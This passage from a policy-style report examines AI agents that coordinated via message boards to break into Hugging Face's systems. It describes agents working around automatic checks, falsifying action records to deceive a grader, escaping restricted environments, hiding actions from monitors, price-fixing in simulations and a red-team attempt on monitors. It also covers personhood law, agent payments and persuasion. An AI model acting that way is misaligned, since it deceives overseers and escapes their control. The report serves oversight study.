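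Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, but refusal does little to protect people if nobody hears about it. Slave revolts often failed because informers reported them, and a human employee who learns of a crime can go to the police. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents search about 1,300 transcripts. The search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. Some of these agents thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Developers could give agents a reporting channel and train them to use it, so this result might not hold for later systems.

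#### Memory

The agents had no memory that lasted from one run to the next, but the message board partly made up for this. OpenAI found that such boards usually began when one agent left a note for itself and others noticed it. An earlier board disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July. Within days, agents had built a new one, started by an agent that did not know about the others' earlier attempts. After 13 July, another group of agents found the new board and adopted the earlier agents' method of signing messages.

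Copies of one model may not need to pass everything on, because they tend to have the same ideas in the same situation. Two agents on the board separately invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other. Erasing such a group's records therefore delays the group but does not remove what led the agents to cooperate. To prevent the group from forming again, a developer would have to change the model or the conditions it works in.

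#### Collusion in markets

Economists have studied whether AI agents cooperate when their owners compete. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of agents based on large language models set prices in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices but could not send each other messages. They soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected those prices. When the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales, the agents set lower prices.

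Andon Labs ran a simulation in which AI models operated competing vending machines and could message each other. It told each model to do whatever it took to maximise its own bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed that the operators fix their prices, and some of its rivals agreed.

In both experiments the agents cooperated against customers because this served the goal each had been given. If cheating on the agreement had served that goal better, each agent would have had a reason to cheat. Some of the agents at OpenAI, by contrast, accepted a loss to help the group. Market experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether AI systems would remain loyal to one another against their owners' interests.

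#### Detection

Groups of agents are easier to notice than single ones because they have to communicate. Even so, OpenAI responded slowly. Its timeline dates the first message between agents to 12 May, and Forlini (2026) reports that staff traced the origins of the breach to 7 May. An internal team saw some of the activity in late May. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI began to shut the runs down only after another alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

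The agents often worked around automatic checks that blocked their next step, but they rarely seemed to consider how to hide from people, so skilful concealment does not explain this delay. They did learn to falsify records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although all the ones that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The agents falsified these entries to deceive the marking program, but the same technique could deceive a human investigator.

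OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not using it on this test. It later found that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, and it now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

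METR had one of its researchers try to defeat this kind of monitoring at Anthropic by acting in place of an AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. The most advanced models still had to reason in words to do hard tasks, so a monitor could read the equivalent of those notes. A model that could plan such an attempt without writing out its reasoning would be much harder to catch.

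## Whether people will go on withholding rights, payment and authority

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had offered them. People can also give AI systems rights, money or authority because it suits them. Rights are the easiest to withhold, because a legislature or a court has to act before a system can have any. Money and authority can pass to AI systems through millions of private decisions.

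### Legal personhood

Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, argues in the draft chapter *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and, for now, none should. States have already given legal personality to companies, Indian temples and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman worries that people would use AI persons to escape liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing.

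The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Utah's statute forbids government bodies in the state to grant or recognise it. The same ban covers bodies of water, plants and animals, so legislators were probably also thinking of campaigns for the rights of nature.

A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property, or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The limits on property and company office matter more to the exclusion scenario than whether the law calls an AI system a person, because a system that controlled a company with no human members, as Bayern proposed, would have much of what it needed without being a legal person itself.

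Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in court that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The rule leaves the legal status of AI systems unchanged, but it removes one reason a firm might have for wanting its systems to become legal persons, since the firm could no longer shift blame onto them so easily.

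Moves towards granting AI systems rights have so far been symbolic. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia, and the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons". Chesterman calls these publicity stunts. But he thinks that if one state created such a person, other states would probably recognise it, as they recognise each other's companies. A small country that wanted the registration fees could then create legal persons that were recognised everywhere except in places with a law like Utah's, which forbids recognising AI as a legal person.

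Public opinion is less settled than the statutes. In 2023 surveys by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, and about one in five thought some AI systems were already sentient. But 69% supported a ban on building sentient AI.

More people may come to think the condition has been met. In a survey of 300 Americans that the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, two-thirds thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience. The more often people used it, the more capacity for experience they attributed to it. Use may encourage the belief, or people inclined to the belief may use chatbots more. Both surveys predate the systems people use now, so they are a poor guide to how a legislature would vote in ten years.

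### Money to spend

AI agents can already pay for things. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced systems that let cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The agent gets a substitute code in place of the card number, and the code works only for that agent and within limits the cardholder has set.

The same year, Google published a protocol that relies on signed instructions. A shopper who is present signs for the exact goods and price. One who is away signs conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200, and the agent can then buy anything that meets them. The signed record lets the shopper, the shop and the bank check afterwards whether the agent kept to its instructions. The shopper owns the account and whatever the agent buys, and owes the debt.

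Software can make contracts without being a legal person. Chesterman notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on digital contracts in the United States, already validates agreements that software concludes, and that courts treat the software's mistakes as its user's. He also says that the legal scholars Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo have compared AI systems with Roman slaves who managed a *peculium*, property their masters let them use. Some of those slaves saved enough to buy their freedom, but a shopping agent can't keep the money it doesn't spend.

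Permission to spend money could still let AI agents divert more resources to their own goals. Suppose a company's agents spend $10 million a year on computing and supplies, and 0.1% of it goes to purchases that serve the agents' own goals. The company would lose $10,000, which an auditor might well miss among thousands of legitimate purchases. The agents would gain power this way only if they had goals of their own and could turn the purchases into something lasting.

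An AI system could control digital currency more easily than a bank account, because whoever has the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it. In 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services in digital dollars without a person approving each payment. A human or a firm has to fund the wallet and remains the legal owner of the money. But if only the AI system had the key, the owner could not recover the money without its help. Owners can avoid this by keeping a key themselves and limiting what the system can spend, so keeping digital currency out of AI systems' control depends on a great many people taking ordinary precautions.

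### A minister without powers

The best-known appointment of an AI system to public office took place in Albania. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an animated figure that had been guiding citizens through the government's website, as minister for artificial intelligence. He promised that Diella would make public contracts free of corruption. He also recommended her in words that could describe an AI system in the exclusion scenario, saying that "she doesn't need to be paid, she has no personal interests", according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*

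The title of minister gave Diella very little authority. DW reported that Rama himself held direct responsibility for the virtual minister. According to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, he said the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that five months after the appointment Diella was technically still a chatbot, and that an IT expert found no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

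By then, an actor who had licensed her face and voice for the website's assistant was suing the government for €1 million, because she had never agreed to become a minister. The opposition had complained to the constitutional court that only real people may sit in the government, according to krone.at's *Weltweit erste KI-Ministerin nun Fall für Justiz*. In December 2025 a court put senior officials of the agency that runs Diella under house arrest in an investigation of alleged bid-rigging. If the allegations are true, people controlled the contracts throughout, and the supposedly incorruptible avatar did not stop them from rigging bids.

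A less publicised part of the plan could matter more. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, the government intended to give each of 83 members of parliament an AI assistant by the end of 2026. The assistants would summarise sessions that a member had missed and suggest responses in debates. Although the assistants would hold no office, a member who relied on one would be in a similar position to the shipping company's owner, who kept her vote but learned about her ships only from her systems.

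AI systems could also gain formal authority by joining company boards. Delaware, where many large American firms are registered, requires directors to be natural persons, but Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund announced in October 2025 that an AI system would join its board with a vote. A single vote on a board of several humans gives the system little control, and the fund's managers can presumably withdraw it. Still, the announcement shows that a state institution was willing to give an AI system a vote.

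### Work that nobody checks step by step

People give AI systems far more authority informally than by appointment. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

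Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. This can be good supervision, since a person who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day soon stops reading, but it requires the person to notice the trouble. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

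Anthropic also studied agents that its customers had built. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of their actions, and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Any single action is therefore unlikely to be irreversible, but at that rate a million actions would include 8,000 that are. These figures are estimates, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic can't see everything that happens on a customer's side.

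Users can take back this sort of authority at any moment by closing a window, but they have little reason to while the work is good. A programmer who went back to checking every line would fall behind colleagues who didn't. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same competitive pressure on firms.

### Deferring to a chatbot

People also defer to AI systems about their private lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful deference in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

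They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values or does next, so they mostly measured the potential for each problem:

- **Reality distortion** is possible when the AI system confirms a delusion or invents facts, for example by agreeing that a user's family is conspiring with the police.
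- **Value judgement distortion** is possible when users leave moral questions to the system, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion** is possible when the system makes personal decisions or writes personal messages that users send unchanged.

A small Claude model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000. In some conversations the harm seemed to have happened already, with users adopting a distorted belief (0.048%) or taking an action that was not really their own (0.018%), typically sending a message they then regretted.

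These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Some users treated Claude as an authority, calling it "Master" and asking its permission for routine decisions. More often, users addressed it as a mentor or an expert. The method was too coarse to count such cases exactly, and it also flagged conversations in which the user played the master and Claude the servant.

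The ratings are approximate. Over 95% were within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels. Someone who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of three of them. The study also covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person over months.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The rise also occurred within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics doesn't explain it. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

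The users' ratings are more direct evidence of whether people will keep their authority. Conversations with potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had already adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The share fell below average only when users had adopted or acted on Claude's judgement, and these users often showed signs of regret. A company that trained its chatbot on immediate approval would therefore get little warning of these problems.

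Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model that scores possible answers during training favours those that encourage deference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite deference and had the model choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. This selection hardly changed how often the answers encouraged deference, so training of this kind would have neither caused nor corrected the problem.

Someone who lets Claude write a message to an ex-partner gives up a little control over their own life, but no AI system gains anything it can keep. The effect on power would be larger if managers and officials deferred in the same way and the systems they consulted all favored the same choices. If a thousand officials asked the same model which supplier to trust, they could give one supplier an advantage none of them intended.

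### Persuasion and attachment

Grace warned that people might willingly hand power to sufficiently persuasive AI systems. If so, laws and access controls would protect people only until a system talked them into changing the rules.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with people who are unusually good at persuasion in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

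The donations make this stronger evidence than an opinion survey, because people had to give something up. It also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would be no better than trained people at persuasion, although they were writing about persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests. Persuading someone to give a little money is also very different from persuading a government to give up authority, because a government has time to reconsider and people who disagree will argue back, perhaps using their own AI systems.

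An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, helps explain where language models' persuasive skill comes from. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, much more than giving it information about the person it was talking to. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Developers therefore have considerable control over how persuasive a system is, and they may find persuasiveness commercially useful.

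In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing its models for persuasion before release. It said it would rely instead on its terms of use, such as a ban on political campaigning, and on monitoring use of the models, according to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*. Those measures could catch a lobbyist who misuses a model, but they seem less suited to catching a model that argues for its own interests in ordinary conversations.

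If people are fond of a system, it may not have to argue for what it gets. Some of the users who got GPT-4o restored described it as a friend or a partner. When OpenAI withdrew the model for the second time, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Those users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. Users' attachment had delayed the withdrawal by six months, when keeping the model cost OpenAI little.

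Legislators have begun to restrict this kind of attachment, but mostly for children. Adults, who vote and run companies, can still form it. A New York law signed on 28 October 2026 bars chatbots from giving users under 18 the impression that the chatbot is human, is alive or has emotions. It also bars chatbots from suggesting a personal relationship with these users or presenting themselves as an authority figure (Khaleej Times, *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots*, 2026). A Colorado law bars chatbots from creating emotional dependence in minors through romantic conversation or by claiming to be human (EIN Presswire, *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill*).

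### Taking access back

The clearest evidence that people can reverse course comes from the summer and autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

| Developer and date | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release | Resumed after two weeks |
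| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs continued |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |

OpenAI's new security rules caused significant costs and delays, and many tasks had to pause until staff moved them to safer systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The extra monitoring adds about 20% to the computing that the monitored work requires. Automated investigators are now meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious action. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach is false,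 they are supposed to stop the activity.

OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before training resumed. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

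Outsiders have not confirmed all of this. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, disclosed that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

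In late September the press reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Grace's optimism depends on corrections like this, in which a firm finds that a system might overstep its authority and declines to release it.

Government action was more mixed. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Illinois has gone further with a law that requires the largest developers to have an independent audit every year. They must also report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in immediate danger, as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill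 that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) explains.

### Whether correction is keeping pace

OpenAI's reactions became much faster during 2026. In the case that led to the Hugging Face attack, 68 days passed between the first message among the agents and the shutdown. In September, the pause seems to have begun on the day of the incident. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the second was simpler because it involved only one model, which used a configuration error to reach the internet. But in the model described earlier, a company that finds a breach in a day has a far higher recovery rate than one that needs two months.

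That rate covers only what people notice. Every correction in the table followed a break-in or a warning about one. When a programmer stops reviewing code or a member of parliament stops reading the minutes, there is no break-in to prompt anyone to reverse the decision. In 2026, people responded poorly to break-ins at first and then began to catch up, but they made hardly any corrections to gradual delegation apart from the laws on children and chatbots.

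The corrections also require people to delegate more work to AI. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. People might have no alternative, because no human team could read everything that tens of thousands of agents do. The recovery rate will therefore increasingly depend on whether the monitoring systems work, and a monitor that shared a blind spot with the agents it watched would add little protection.

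Competition determines how long a pause can last. The two OpenAI pauses with known lengths add up to about 25 days. If a rival's METR time horizon had kept doubling every 3.5 months, the fastest rate reported, it would have grown by about 18% in that time and more than tripled in six months. OpenAI fell behind by less than 18%, because it did not halt all its research. The pauses show that a leading firm will accept a short delay, but not whether it would accept one long enough to lose its lead.

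OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025). OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and not to raise the overall risk of severe harm by much. If every developer had such a clause, one developer's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards could lead the others to loosen their rules too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

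OpenAI's revenue reportedly stalled in the autumn while Anthropic's kept growing, which will not have encouraged restraint. The shelved model may have had nothing to do with this, but OpenAI's managers will have the contrast in mind when they next decide whether to delay a release.

Governments face a similar problem. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but later replaced it with a narrower one, after its governor warned that the original would hamper innovation. Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and Congress has done little, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. States can resist this pressure better if they act together. Legislators in Illinois estimate that their state, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market, too much for a developer to abandon easily. No comparable group of countries has agreed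 on binding limits. The companies that signed the White House accord are all American, so the accord places no obligation on their Chinese competitors.
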